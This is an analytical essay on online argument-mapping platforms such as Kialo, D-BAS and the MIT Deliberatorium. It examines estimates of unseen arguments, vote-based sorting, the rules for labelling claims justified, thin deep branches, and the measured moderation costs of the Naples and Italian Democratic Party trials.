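The estimate is crude for small samples. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a proof by the statistician Herbert Robbins that the average squared error is at most 1/n, whatever the mix of common and rare points. With 100 contributions, the typical error could be as large as 0.1, so if the estimate is 0.2, the true chance of a new point might easily be 0.1 or 0.3. With 1,000 contributions, the typical error is at most about 0.03.

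A related formula, by Good and Toulmin, estimates how many new points a second crowd of the same size would add. It alternately adds and subtracts the number of points that came up once, twice, three times and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) illustrates it with butterflies that the naturalist Alexander Corbet trapped in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times, and the full sum gives an estimate of 75 new species for another two years of trapping. In the bus example, suppose 20 points came up once, 12 twice, 7 three times, 5 four times and 3 five times, which accounts for all 100 contributions. A second hundred people should then add about 20 − 12 + 7 − 5 + 3 = 13 points to the first 47. The formula becomes unreliable when the second crowd is much larger than the first.

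Nobody seems to have published work applying either formula to an argument tree. *Estimating the number of unseen species* lists uses ranging from vocabulary and passwords to bacteria and immune cells, but not arguments. The closest established practice is in interview research, where many guidelines recommend continuing until new interviews bring up few or no new themes. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* questions that target, because researchers usually want the most important themes rather than every theme. The same doubt applies to debates, where a 0.2 chance of a new point matters little if the new points are trivial.

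Good–Turing is also misleading when applied to a finished tree. If moderators have merged every duplicate, each point appears once, so n₁/n, the estimated probability that the next contribution is new, is 1. D-BAS comes close to this case. Its field test produced 255 statements, and users flagged only five as duplicates. If each of the five repeated a different statement, about 245 points came up once, and the estimate is 0.96. But D-BAS showed users similar existing statements as they typed, and they could select one instead of repeating it, so most repeats were never counted.

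A platform could get usable data by asking a sample of newcomers for their arguments before showing them the tree. Someone would still have to decide which answers make the same point, and a stricter standard for a match would make more answers look unique and raise the estimate. The newcomers also have to answer independently. If half of them have just watched the same television debate, they will repeat each other more than the wider public would, and the estimate will be too low for that public.

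### The case for long lists

A limit of, say, 20 replies per claim would solve the reader's problem, but it would exclude later points, which may be the ones worth having. Most people who think about free buses will think of cost, cars and poverty. Perhaps one in a thousand drives a bus and knows that the depot has no room for the extra buses that more passengers would require. A crowd of 100 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, compared with 63% for a crowd of 1,000 and 95% for a crowd of 3,000.

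*Reason against the machine* (2022), a review of 85 publications on the design of online deliberation, argues for large crowds because small groups miss most rare ideas. Citing later work by Klein, it describes people's ideas as having a long tail, meaning that a few are very common and a great many are rare. But it also notes that people need help to take in what a large crowd produces.

The argument for breadth is that nobody can tell in advance which rare points will matter, so a platform should collect them all and then help readers choose. Because many rare points are mistaken or irrelevant, the strength of this argument depends on how well the platform helps readers choose.

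### What impact votes measure

When a discussion has voting switched on, Kialo uses impact votes to place higher-rated replies nearer the top of each list. Kialo Edu describes impact as veracity plus relevance, so voters should consider how convincing a claim is and how much it bears on the claim directly above it. A middling score can therefore belong to a true claim that is beside the point or to a relevant claim that few people believe, and the reader cannot tell which.

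A more serious weakness is that people can rate a claim without reading the replies below it. Someone can give a 4 to "Free buses would draw people out of their cars" without opening the con underneath, which might refute it. The claim then stays at the top of the list, while the con is one level down, where a hurried reader won't see it.

Kialo's *Guided Voting* describes a tool that leads users through all the claims they have not yet rated. It starts with the top three levels, then moves to levels 4 to 6, and so on down. A user who relies on it will rate a claim at level 3 before reaching any of the replies to it. The tool asks users to review inconsistent votes, such as a high rating for both a con and the claim it attacks. But users see this prompt only if they reach the con, and they can skip whole branches.

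Votes are also scarce. Kialo's totals for 2023 work out at roughly 1.4 votes per claim. *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (Liu, Ou and colleagues, 2021) used 47,219 Kialo claims on 741 topics. An earlier team had sorted claims into three impact classes where there were enough votes and enough agreement between voters. Only 7,386 claims, or 16%, had such a label, and 58% of those were in the top class. This makes it hard to rank claims by votes, because most have no reliable score and most of the others share the top class.

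Liu and colleagues also used a classifier to label how each claim relates to the one above it. Claims labelled as restatements were more likely than average to be in the top class. This suggests that voters do not reliably push down a claim that merely rewords the one it replies to, which Kialo counts as a duplicate. The evidence is weak, because the classifier was right only 58% of the time on its own test data, and a restatement in this sense can add detail.

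### How the order of reading changes what looks justified

Young and colleagues measured how much sorting by votes helps someone who stops reading early. They simulated readers who read the claims in a given order, and after each claim compared what the reader would conclude with what the whole tree supports.

The comparison uses a label, "justified", that a program computes from the tree's shape. A claim is justified if no justified claim defeats it, but it may still be false. Young and colleagues call such claims winning arguments. A leaf is always justified because nobody has replied to it. A con defeats the claim above it, and a pro under the con also defeats that claim. In Young and colleagues' version, a con against a pro also defeats the claim that the pro supports.

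Here is their own small example, with bus claims filled in:

- Thesis: The city should make its buses free.
  - Pro (cars): Free buses would draw people out of their cars.
    - Pro (survey): Many drivers say that they would switch.
    - Con (distance): Most drivers live too far from a bus stop.
      - Pro (suburbs): Only a third of the suburbs have a stop.

In the whole tree, the distance con defeats both the claim about cars and the thesis. The justified claims are survey, distance and suburbs.

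A simulated reader starts with the thesis and follows replies down to a leaf, then goes back up to the nearest claim with unread replies and continues from there. The sorting rule decides which reply comes first. For example, if the survey claim was posted before the distance claim but has worse votes, it comes first when replies are sorted from oldest to newest and second when they are sorted by votes. At each stage, the reader has seen a partial tree with its own justified claims. The score is the number of claims justified in both the partial tree and the whole tree, divided by the number justified in at least one of them.

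| Claims read | Looks justified, earliest first | Score | Looks justified, most liked first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thesis | 0 | thesis | 0 |
| 2 | thesis, cars | 0 | thesis, cars | 0 |
| 3 | thesis, cars, survey | 0.20 | distance | 0.33 |
| 4 | survey, distance | 0.67 | distance, suburbs | 0.67 |
| 5 | survey, distance, suburbs | 1 | survey, distance, suburbs | 1 |

After three claims, the earliest-first reader thinks that free buses have won, while the most-liked-first reader has already read the objection. The average score over all stages, including a score of 0 before reading anything, is 0.31 for the earliest-first order and 0.33 for the most-liked-first order.

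Young and colleagues ran this comparison on all 4,365 trees, turning votes into likes in two ways. The even version divides the average rating by 4. The other weights each rating by how common it was across the dataset, so a 2 oddly counts for slightly more than a 3. Claims without votes received a middle value, and when two claims tied, the earlier one came first. They also tested a plain chronological order, in which the reader jumps between branches. The first column below gives the median across trees of the average score over a full reading. The other two describe a reader who stops after five claims.

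| Order of reading | Full reading, median | Five claims, median | Five claims, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, jumping between branches | 0.393 | 0.150 | 0.172 |
| Branch by branch, earliest first | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.203 |
| Branch by branch, most liked first (even weights) | 0.448 | 0.200 | 0.220 |
| Branch by branch, most liked first (weights by frequency) | 0.447 | 0.200 | 0.219 |

Most-liked-first scores higher than earliest-first, and with so many trees the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two ways of counting likes work equally well. But the improvement over a full reading is small, at 0.015, compared with 0.040 for finishing one branch before starting another. A reader of five claims scores about 0.2 under any of the branch-by-branch orders. That score is low partly because five claims can cover only so much of a tree. If a tree had 15 justified claims,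 even a perfect choice of five would score only one third.

Sorting by votes might make more difference in a better test. Where nobody has voted, the most-liked-first order is the same as the earliest-first order, so scarce votes make the two rules look more alike than they are. The trees were also small, with 29 claims on average. Sorting should matter most for long lists, such as the one with 58 replies, where a reader of the top five misses 53, but the published averages do not separate out such lists.

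Under the measure's rule about pros, one undefeated con against one of ten pros defeats the thesis, whereas most people would discard that pro and consider the other nine. The measure also counts every justified claim equally, so a reader can score well and still be wrong about the thesis. Real visitors to Kialo see the replies to a claim side by side and may scan the whole list before opening any branch, but the experiment used simulated readers and did not test that order.

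### Showing one argument at a time

D-BAS, developed at the University of Düsseldorf, handles long lists by hiding most of their entries. Krauthoff, Meter and colleagues describe it in *D-BAS* as a dialogue with earlier participants. A user picks a proposal, says whether they are for or against it, and gives a reason. The program then searches for an earlier user's argument that attacks this reason, and shows only that one.

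The user can reject the argument's premise, accept the whole argument, accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows, say that a stronger argument points the other way, or move on. The third option is useful because a Kialo tree has no place to challenge the step between two claims. The user supports the chosen reaction with an existing statement or a new one, and the program looks for an attack on that statement. The exchange ends when it finds none.

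For the field test in May 2017, the university invited its computer science students to discuss how to cope with student numbers that had more than doubled in three years. The organisers started the discussion with two proposals and a few arguments for and against each. Over nearly three weeks the site had 318 visitors, and 47 of them logged in, which was required for writing. They contributed 255 statements, including 22 new proposals, and these formed 235 arguments. The proposals attracted 13 statements each on average, in chains typically three or four arguments long. Krauthoff and colleagues found no duplicates apart from the five that users had flagged.

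The students attacked the argument the program showed them 393 times and supported it 44 times, and the researchers judged that all of these reactions made sense. But the participants were computer science students discussing a shared problem, and no comparison group used a tree or a forum, so the result may owe as much to the participants as to the program's design.

A D-BAS user sees little more than one path, and the program's choice of attack determines which one. Because the program responds with objections, users see the case against their own view first, which should help counter balkanization. They can also lose track of where they are in the debate. In the survey after the test, participants rated D-BAS's clarity and predictability less favourably than most of its other qualities, and the developers planned to add a small map of the surrounding arguments. D-BAS also still relies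 on a list at the start of each conversation, where users choose a proposal, and by the end of the test that list had 24 entries.

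## Why deep branches stay thin and what that does to the verdict

A long list of replies also divides the readers. Suppose 1,000 people visit the bus debate, where every claim has four replies, and each visitor follows a random chain of replies without stopping early. On average, each claim at level 1 gets 250 readers, and each claim at level 5 gets about one. If one reader in a hundred would notice a flaw in a claim and post a con about it, someone will probably do so at level 1 but probably not at level 5.

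| Level of the flawed claim | Readers | Chance that somebody posts the con |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 92% |
| 2 | 63 | 47% |
| 3 | 16 | 15% |
| 4 | 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 1 | 1% |

Real trees branch less further down, so readers are divided among fewer claims, but many visitors read only the top. Either way, a flaw deep in the tree has a good chance of going uncorrected because few people see it.

### The 2020 crawl of Kialo

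Boschi and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of where replies fall in real trees. They followed 1,120 topic tags on Kialo and collected 1,560 discussions up to 28 January 2020, when a change to the site broke the crawler. They dropped discussions with fewer than twenty claims, empty text or deleted branches, which left 1,511 trees. Agarwal and Young counted 324,373 replies in the same crawl.

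The 1,511 trees had a mean of 204 claims, a median of 68 and a standard deviation of 463. The typical tree is small, but the smaller half of the trees can hold at most 17% of all the claims, so most claims belong to larger trees.

Boschi and colleagues describe the debates as balanced, with pros making up 40% to 60% of the replies in the "vast majority" of trees. The labels on their charts seem to support a weaker claim. They put 770 trees, or 51% of the total, in that range. Another 127 trees had at most 30% pros, and 84 had at least 70%, so most of the trees outside the balanced range must lean moderately one way or the other.

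The researchers believed that their 1,560 debates were almost all the public debates on Kialo. Yet Sahitaj and colleagues later had 5,687 discussions, and Kialo's own total for 2023 was more than 18,000. Dropping small trees cannot explain the gap, because 1,560 is the count from before the cleaning. Kialo probably grew a lot in those years, but the crawl would also have missed any debate that appeared neither under a tag nor in the site's public list.

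### Why the chart of replies peaks in the middle

Boschi and colleagues plotted the average number of replies at each level. In balanced trees, the average was highest around the middle of the chart, and they concluded that claims deeper in a discussion get less scrutiny. The conclusion is plausible, but the chart is easy to misread because trees are aligned by their deepest level instead of by their thesis. If the deepest tree in the chart has depth 25, the thesis of a tree with depth 5 appears at level 20.

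The next table does the same for the bus tree and an invented tree of depth 5, which has 1, 6, 6, 4, 2 and 1 claims at successive levels. Each entry is the average number of replies per claim.

| Level in the chart | Bus tree | Deeper tree | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4 (the thesis) | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
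| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average rises at level 3, though replies do not increase with level in either tree. The peak in the Kialo chart could likewise come from the theses of medium-sized trees. That would fit the earlier crawl by Young and colleagues, where the top claim had about ten times as many replies as the average claim below it. The fall at the far end of the chart is also partly automatic, because the deepest level of any tree contains only claims without replies.

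The same method explains why one of the charts for attack-heavy trees covers levels 36 to 48. The researchers plotted only levels with data from at least ten trees. Few trees can have been close to 48 levels deep, so most claims in that chart must come from much shallower trees that the method shifted to the right.

Boschi and colleagues suggest that users may tire as they go down a thread, but they did not test this and leave separating fatigue from other causes to future work. Fatigue may well contribute, but fewer readers reach the deeper levels even without it, as the first table shows. Claims near the top are also older and more general, which would also produce this pattern.

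Other Kialo datasets do count levels from the thesis down, but only for some claims. In *The Role of Pragmatic and Discourse Context in Determining Argument Impact*, Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie (2020) counted levels for the 7,386 claims whose impact labels Liu and colleagues later used. Each claim had at least five votes and more than 60% agreement among voters.

| Level | Claims selected | Average per level |
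|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,524 | 1,524 |
| 2 | 1,977 | 1,977 |
| 3 | 1,181 | 1,181 |
| 4–5 | 1,436 | 718 |
| 6–10 | 1,115 | 223 |
| Over 10 | 153 | – |

In a full tree with four replies per claim, each level would have four times as many claims as the one above. Here level 2 has 1.3 times as many as level 1, and the numbers fall after that. The table leaves out claims without enough votes, so it can't show whether the deeper levels lacked claims or only lacked voters.

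The other figures also suggest shallow trees with a few very long exchanges. *Determining Relative Argument Specificity and Stance for Complex Argumentative Structures* (Durmus, Ladhak and Cardie, 2019) describes 95,312 Kialo claims on 741 topics, where most lines of argument are two to six levels deep. Liu and colleagues report an average of 3.5 steps from the thesis to a claim.

Penzo, Longa and colleagues (2024), in *Putting Context in Context*, extracted 138,339 chains of claims from Kialo. Chains too long for their language model made up about 1% of the training data, where they averaged 17 claims, and 8% of the test data. They kept all chains from one thesis in the same part of the data, so the difference suggests that very long chains cluster in particular debates. None of these works seems to give the average number of replies at each level below the thesis, which is needed to tell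 how quickly scrutiny falls.

### How the last reply decides the verdict

Thin branches strongly affect which claims are labelled "justified", because a program that computes the label starts from the leaves, which are justified by default. A claim with replies is justified if all its pros are justified and none of its cons is. The program applies this rule level by level up to the thesis.

In the bus debate, one con against the thesis that buses should be free is that they would lose money. The con below it is that a national grant would replace the lost fares. Nobody has answered the grant claim, so it is justified, the lost-money con is not, and the thesis stands.

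Suppose one person knows that the grant ends after two years. If they post this as a con, the grant claim loses its label, the lost-money con regains its own, and the free-bus thesis falls. If they never open the branch, the thesis stands, even though the grant still ends after two years. On a path made up only of cons, the thesis stands if the number of cons is even and falls if it is odd, so the verdict favors whoever posted last.

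The reply that changes such a verdict can take weeks to arrive. In a real Kialo chain from Penzo and colleagues, the thesis is that people should donate to organisations that help gorillas instead of starving children. Within seven hours, a user replied that saving gorillas does less for the donor's own well-being. Almost eight days after the thesis, a second user objected that personal "return on investment" should not guide charity. The first user answered three weeks later that there is nothing wrong with benefiting from helping others. Anyone evaluating a crawl from those three weeks would have labelled the second user's objection justified.

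The rule also has two versions, which can give different verdicts. Under the step-by-step version, the grant claim defeats the lost-money con, so the pro beneath that con, that fares pay for a third of the service, no longer matters. In the version that Young and colleagues used, an unanswered pro under a con defeats the thesis directly. The fares claim would still defeat the free-bus thesis, even though the con connecting them has already been defeated. Boschi and colleagues set out both versions but base their probabilities on the step-by-step one.

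Newer methods also depend on what people happen to have written. *GRASP* (2026) prompts a language model to ignore whether arguments are true and rank them by how well they withstand the attacks present in the debate, so an attack that nobody posted cannot lower an argument's rank.

### The chance that a claim is justified

Boschi and colleagues turned the step-by-step rule into a formula. Let q be the chance that a reply is a pro, and let p_h be the chance that a claim at level h is justified. A reply does no harm to the claim above it if it is a justified pro or a con that has lost its label. The chance of this is

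r = q × p_(h+1) + (1 − q) × (1 − p_(h+1)).

A claim with k replies is justified only if all k are harmless. If the replies are independent, that chance is r^k. Averaging over the possible numbers of replies gives

p_h = Σ p(k|h) × r^k,

where p(k|h) is the share of claims at level h that have k replies. The calculation starts at the deepest level, where every claim is a leaf and the chance is 1, and works upward.

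In a balanced debate q is ½, and r becomes ½ × p_(h+1) + ½ × (1 − p_(h+1)), which is ½ whatever p_(h+1) is. A claim with k replies is then justified with probability 1/2^k. A leaf is always justified, and a claim with one reply has an even chance. The bus thesis, with four replies, has a 6% chance. With seven replies, roughly the average for the top claims that Young and colleagues studied, the chance is 0.8%. Only the number of replies affects a claim's chance of being justified, so in this model the label measures how little attention the claim has had.

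Even if the model accounted for merit, a sound claim with many replies could be less likely to be justified than a weak claim with few. In a real debate, a sound claim should attract better pros and weaker cons, which the model leaves out. But suppose each reply to a sound claim is harmless 90% of the time, and each reply to a weak claim only 50%. A sound claim with seven replies is justified with probability 0.9^7, or 48%. A weak claim is justified with probability 50% if it has one reply, and is certain to be justified if it has none. Merit helps, but one harmful reply is enough to defeat a claim, so each additional reply lowers its chance of being justified.

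Debates with mostly pros or mostly cons behave differently. The simplest case is a single chain, in which every claim except the last has one reply.

| Steps above the leaf | 10% pros | 50% pros | 90% pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

When most replies are cons, claims alternate by level between likely to lose and likely to win, as in the grant example. When most are pros, a claim's chance of winning falls steadily towards the thesis, because claims nearer the top have more claims below them, any of which might be a successful con. Boschi and colleagues proved that both patterns hold whenever the spread of reply counts is the same at every level above the deepest, and they confirmed this on simulated trees.

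Kialo trees do not meet that condition. In the real data, the share of justified claims at each level closely followed the share of leaves, whether the debate was hostile, balanced or supportive. For supportive debates, the researchers suggest reading from the deepest level upward, since justified claims are most common there, but readers who did this would start with the claims that the fewest people have checked.

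### Counting only claims that have replies

Because leaves get their label for nothing, Boschi and colleagues also calculated the share of justified claims without them:

(justified claims − leaves) ÷ (all claims − leaves).

Suppose a level has 100 claims. Seventy are leaves, which all count as justified, and 10 of the other 30 are also justified. Then 80% of the level is justified, but only 33% of the claims that somebody has answered are.

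In balanced Kialo trees, the corrected share still rose towards the bottom but never went much above 0.4. The formula accounts for the rise, since answered claims near the bottom have fewer replies and so fewer chances to lose. In attack-heavy trees, the alternation between levels became visible once the leaves no longer hid it, while the pattern in supportive trees stayed the same.

Leaf claims can still decide the result if they are left out of the count. On the bus path, the grant claim would no longer count as a justified claim, but it would still defeat the con about lost money, so the thesis would stand.

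Boschi and colleagues propose some changes to the rule itself, such as giving more weight to claims with many likes or replies. Another is to call a claim justified if most of its replies are harmless, so that one bad reply is no longer enough to defeat it. In the balanced model, a claim with any odd number of replies would then have exactly a ½ chance of being justified, and popular claims would no longer be at a disadvantage. But ten weak pros could outweigh one decisive con, and anyone could create a majority by posting duplicates. Leaves would still need a separate rule.

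### What gets lost along a path

A claim can support the one above it and still be irrelevant two levels up. Consider this path:

- Claim: Free buses would ease rush-hour traffic.
  - Pro: Free buses would draw people out of their cars.
    - Pro: Many families drive to the cinema because parking costs less than their bus fares.

The cinema claim is a good reason to think that free buses would replace some car trips, but it has no bearing on the rush hour, because few families go to the cinema then. This objection belongs under the parent claim, as a con saying that the drivers who would switch mostly travel at other times. It doesn't belong under the cinema claim, which is true and does support its parent. To see this, a contributor has to keep the rush hour in mind while reading about cinemas.

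The labelling rule makes the problem worse. If somebody posts that the cinema has closed, the cinema claim loses its label, and so do both claims above it. The rush-hour claim loses its label because of an irrelevant fact. Boschi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats support almost as logical necessity. They defend this as deliberate scepticism, suited to online debates where trust is low, but here it is applied to a claim that nobody has given any reason to doubt.

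The meaning of a claim can also change as people reply to it. On his own site, Socratrees, Jeuris noticed that some users changed how specific a statement was by adding arguments to it. After a few replies about cinemas, readers may take "Free buses would draw people out of their cars" as a claim about leisure trips.

Tests with language models suggest that most of a claim's context is in the claim directly above it. Durmus and colleagues (2019) found that the further apart two claims on a path were, the harder it was to tell whether one supported or opposed the other. Liu and colleagues give an example from a debate on whether torture is acceptable for interrogating prisoners. One con is hard to connect to the thesis unless the reader has also seen the pro between them, namely that torture can make prisoners reveal information.

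Penzo and colleagues trained a model to label replies as pros or cons. Its macro F1 score was 72.8 with only the reply as input and 81.2 with the claim above included. Adding the text of the whole chain lowered the score slightly, to 80.5. Agarwal and Young did get some benefit from including earlier claims, and got the most when they gave less weight to claims further up the path. These were small models that may have handled long inputs poorly, so the results are better evidence of which claims are closely related than of how much context a careful person could use.

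People take context into account when they vote. Durmus and colleagues (2020) found that the same claim sometimes received different impact ratings in different places. A reader who reaches a deep claim from a search or a link, without reading the path to it, may therefore judge it quite differently from someone who read down from the thesis.

Readers who stop near the top have the opposite problem, because a rebuttal is always one level below the claim it defeats. On the bus path, someone who stops at the lost-money con will think the case for free buses has failed. The reply one level down reverses that verdict, and the con about the grant ending reverses it again. Boschi and colleagues suggest marking justified claims and highlighting those that could easily lose the label. The marks would alert readers to rebuttals they had not opened. But an unanswered claim would always be marked as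 justified, so the mark would need the number of replies beside it.

### Telling a settled point from a neglected one

A short branch is not necessarily a bad one. "Only a third of the suburbs have a stop" may have no replies because it comes with a route map and nobody disputes it. Boschi and colleagues present both sides. An unanswered claim may be sound, because people in a lively debate seldom leave a false one unchallenged, but a claim that others have answered has at least had some examination.

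A lack of objections to a claim means more when more people have read it. If f is the share of readers who would post an objection, the chance that n readers all say nothing is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit on f. The limit is about 1% after 300 silent readers, about 10% after 30, and 53% after four, which rules out almost nothing. Many people who have an objection never post it, so the share who disagree could be much higher than f. If only one in ten people with an objection would post it, 300 silent readers are compatible with about 10% of them having one.

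The published descriptions of Kialo datasets mention votes, authors and posting times, but apparently not how many people opened each claim. Votes are the nearest substitute. In the 2020 dataset from Durmus and colleagues, 19,512 of 47,219 claims had at least three votes, which leaves 59% with two or fewer. A leaf with thirty high ratings is more likely to be settled than one with no ratings. But a reader who thinks a claim is worthless can rate it 0 without replying, and the claim remains a leaf, which counts as justified under the rule.

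A leaf may also have no replies because it is new. The charity objection got its first reply after three weeks, so a leaf that is only a few days old may still get one. A fair comparison would set each leaf's age against the usual delay between replies in the same debate.

An experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers would draw a random sample of leaves from every level, show new readers each leaf with its full path, and ask for their strongest reply. Judges who did not know each leaf's level would then decide which replies were relevant, new and damaging. If deep branches are short because their points are settled, their leaves should produce few such replies. Adding the good replies to the trees and recomputing the labels would show how many theses get a different verdict. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published.

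People asked to object will find something to say about almost anything, so the sample should include leaves that hundreds of visitors have already read without replying. If the new readers found as many good objections to those leaves as to the deep ones, a lack of readers would be a poor explanation for why the deep leaves have no replies.

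## The work of moderators and what it costs

Moderators are best placed to send readers to neglected leaves, but they spend most of their time on each day's new claims. How much time this takes depends on how strict the platform is. On the Deliberatorium, moderators check every post before publishing it, and researchers have counted posts and hours in several of its trials, so its record is the best available guide to how much work it takes to keep a tree orderly.

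### One post on its way into the map

A Deliberatorium map might have the question "How should the city improve its buses?" with "Make the buses free" as one of the ideas under it. A resident wants to write, "Free buses would help people who can't afford a car, and the council could pay for them by raising parking charges, though drivers would hate that."

Klein (2011), in *The MIT Deliberatorium*, divides the author's work into unbundling, locating and entering. Unbundling means splitting the text into single points, and this sentence has three. Locating means searching the map for where each one belongs. The point about people without cars is already there, so the resident should improve the existing post if they have anything to add. Parking charges answer a different question, namely how the city would replace the fares. If nobody has asked it, the resident enters three new posts: the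 question as an issue under "Make the buses free", "Raise parking charges" as an idea below the issue, and the drivers' reaction as a con below the idea.

The new posts start out as pending, so only moderators can see them. A moderator checks whether each post makes a single point, has the right label and is in the right place. If the resident labels "Raise parking charges" a pro, the moderator leaves a comment explaining that the post answers a question and should be labelled an idea. Once the resident corrects the label, the moderator certifies the post, and everyone can read, edit, discuss and rate it. Klein calls the moderator an honest broker, who takes no side on parking charges.

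Holding posts for review can itself cause duplication, because other users may write the same thing before the held posts appear. The average number of pending posts is the number that arrive per day multiplied by the average wait in days. If 170 arrive each day and wait twelve hours, an average of 85 are hidden at any moment, and a user who searches the map for duplicates won't find them.

### What the students in Naples produced

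The first large test took place at the University of Naples in December 2007. Over three weeks, 220 master's students in information engineering debated what use Italy should make of biofuels. According to Klein's account on the Management Innovation eXchange, they wrote nearly 2,000 posts, and subject experts judged the resulting map remarkably comprehensive and well organised. At first, about two thirds of the posts arrived with the right structure, and by the end about 85% did. Most of the others needed only a simple correction, such as changing an idea to a pro.

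*Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation* (Gurkan, Iandoli and colleagues, 2010) gives different totals, 160 people and around 5,000 posts, for what appears to be the same trial. Klein's 2011 slides probably explain the gap in posts. They list about 3,000 posts, of which moderators certified about 1,900, and another 2,000 or so comments in the discussion threads. The lower total matches the number of certified posts, and the higher one matches all posts and comments combined. The 160 may be the students who took an active part.

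These numbers also make the students' accuracy look less impressive. About 1,100 posts, more than a third, never became visible to readers. They may have been duplicates, off-topic remarks, abandoned drafts or posts still in the queue when the trial ended. The slides use the two-thirds figure for posts that needed no changes before certification, so it seems to exclude those 1,100. If so, only about 1,270 of the 3,000 posts, or 42%, went straight into the map.

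The students did get better. According to Klein's slides, the number of times a moderator had to step in before certifying a post fell by 35% after the first week. Some careless students could have given up, but coaching more likely explains a drop that size. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate* pointed out that the students may have thought their participation would affect their course grade, which would have given them a reason to persevere that visitors to a public site lack.

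Much of the debate took place outside the map. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that the students used other channels for the kind of conversation that the map's format inhibited. There were two comments for every three posts, so moderators who looked after only the map would have missed much of what people were saying.

### Two moderators or sixteen

Accounts of Naples differ on how much moderation it took. On the Management Innovation eXchange, Klein wrote that two part-time moderators were enough. MIT Sloan Management Review reported the researchers' estimate that 5% to 10% of active users need to be moderators, and in his slides Klein recommends one for every 20 active authors, which is 5%. Gurkan and colleagues concluded that the map needed substantial moderation to keep it organised and to make users confident with the format.

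For 160 active users, 5–10% would mean eight to sixteen moderators. The accounts are compatible if only about 40 students were writing regularly, since each of two moderators could then look after 20 authors. It may also be that the researchers had two moderators but wanted eight. Klein gave the lower figure while presenting the Deliberatorium in a competition for management ideas, and its low running cost was one of its selling points.

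Moderators' workload probably depends more on the amount of coaching than on the number of users. The 3,000 posts arrived over about 18 days, or 167 a day. If a moderator spends two minutes on each, the daily work takes five and a half hours, which two part-timers can manage. If each post takes ten minutes, because the moderator writes a comment and later checks the correction, the daily work takes 28 hours, or seven people working four hours each.

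Intel later used the Deliberatorium to discuss how far the company should open its computing tools and data to users. This time one moderator supported 73 contributors with very little effort, according to Klein's account on the Management Innovation eXchange. Taking part was voluntary, so people who disliked the format could stay away, and the moderator never had to coach them.

None of these ratios comes from a crowd of thousands. At 5%, a debate with 10,000 active authors would need 500 moderators, who would have to agree on where posts belong. The ratio might also rise as the debate grows, because each new post has to fit into a larger map.

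### The trial in the Italian Democratic Party

Naples had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much moderation a forum would have needed. *From shouting matches to argument maps* (Klein, Spada and Paulson, 2023) describes a trial in the spring of 2012 that allows this comparison. An online community within the Italian Democratic Party, which wanted to consult members between elections, recruited 640 volunteers to discuss reform of Italy's electoral law. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 160, balanced for characteristics such as age, education and interest in the topic. Two groups used the Deliberatorium, and two used a forum built from the same software without the map.

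Ten graduate students moderated the forums and maps for three weeks. They only removed spam and abuse from the forums, but in the maps they certified posts, corrected their labels and positions, and wrote to authors whose posts were unclear. Authors were notified of every change and could reject it.

Of the 640 volunteers, 373 (58%) logged in at least once and 194 (30%) wrote at least one post. The deliberation ended with 152 participants in each condition. Afterwards the moderators also turned the forum discussions into argument maps so that the researchers could compare the two.

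| | Maps | Forums |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation during the debate | 42 hours | 3 hours |
| Recoding into a map afterwards | – | 160 hours |
| Ideas | 78 | 290 |
| Arguments per idea | more than twice the forums' figure | – |
| Logins per user | 3.9 | 4.7 |

The maps took fourteen times as much moderation as the forum while the debate was running, most of it in the first week. Participants also found the forum easier to use and felt that they understood each other better and collaborated more smoothly there. Only 95 people answered the survey, so these ratings may not represent everyone, but the activity logs are consistent with them. Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2017) report in *Supporting argumentation in online political debate* that the forum produced more activity and more ideas.

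Map users viewed and rated each other's posts more than forum users did, and were less likely to add arguments to their own ideas. Quinto (2020), in *Reply structure and participation in online conversations enabled by argumentation platforms*, found that a few speakers became highly central in the forum, while the map created more links between users from different subgroups.

The maps had more arguments per idea, but the forums had 3.7 times as many ideas, so the maps would have needed 3.7 times as many arguments per idea to match the forums' total. If the true ratio was only a little over two, the forum users wrote many more arguments overall.

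The forum produced more ideas than the map, but some of its 290 were repeats. Quinto found more redundant ideas in the forum, as Klein's theory predicts. But 73% of the forum's ideas would have to be repeats for its count of distinct ideas to fall to the map's 78. That is possible, given what happened at Google, but it would be a lot for three weeks of debate about electoral law. The map may also have discouraged some new ideas along with the duplicates, because people had to search and classify before they could post.

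Klein, Spada and Paulson sensibly recommend using a forum while a group is looking for ideas and moving to a map when it has to weigh the most promising ones. They also point out that the maps, though harder to use, did not drive people away. The same number of people took part in both conditions, and new users kept arriving until the last day. But everyone in the trial belonged to the same political camp and had signed up for an experiment, and both facts probably made them more patient than the average visitor.

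### Whether the forum should pay for its harvest

Harvesting is the work of turning a finished discussion into a usable summary. Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) includes the 160 hours of recoding in the forums' total, which comes to 163 hours, compared with 42 for the maps. On that basis, the forums took almost four times as many hours as the maps.

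Counting the recoding time against the forum is fair only if someone would have turned the forum into a map anyway. The researchers did so because they needed two maps to compare, but nobody harvests the ideas from most forums. If p is the chance that an organiser would have the forum recoded, the forum takes an expected 3 + 160p hours of work. This equals the map's 42 hours when p is 39/160, or about 24%, so an organiser who would recode a smaller share of forums than that can expect to save time by running forums instead of maps.

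An organiser might also want something simpler than a map, such as a list of the main proposals with the best objection to each, which could take a day or two to compile. If extracting what the organiser needs from the forum takes less than 39 hours, the forum still takes less work than the map. Even with a finished map, a party leader who wants two pages on electoral reform needs somebody to read the map and write the summary.

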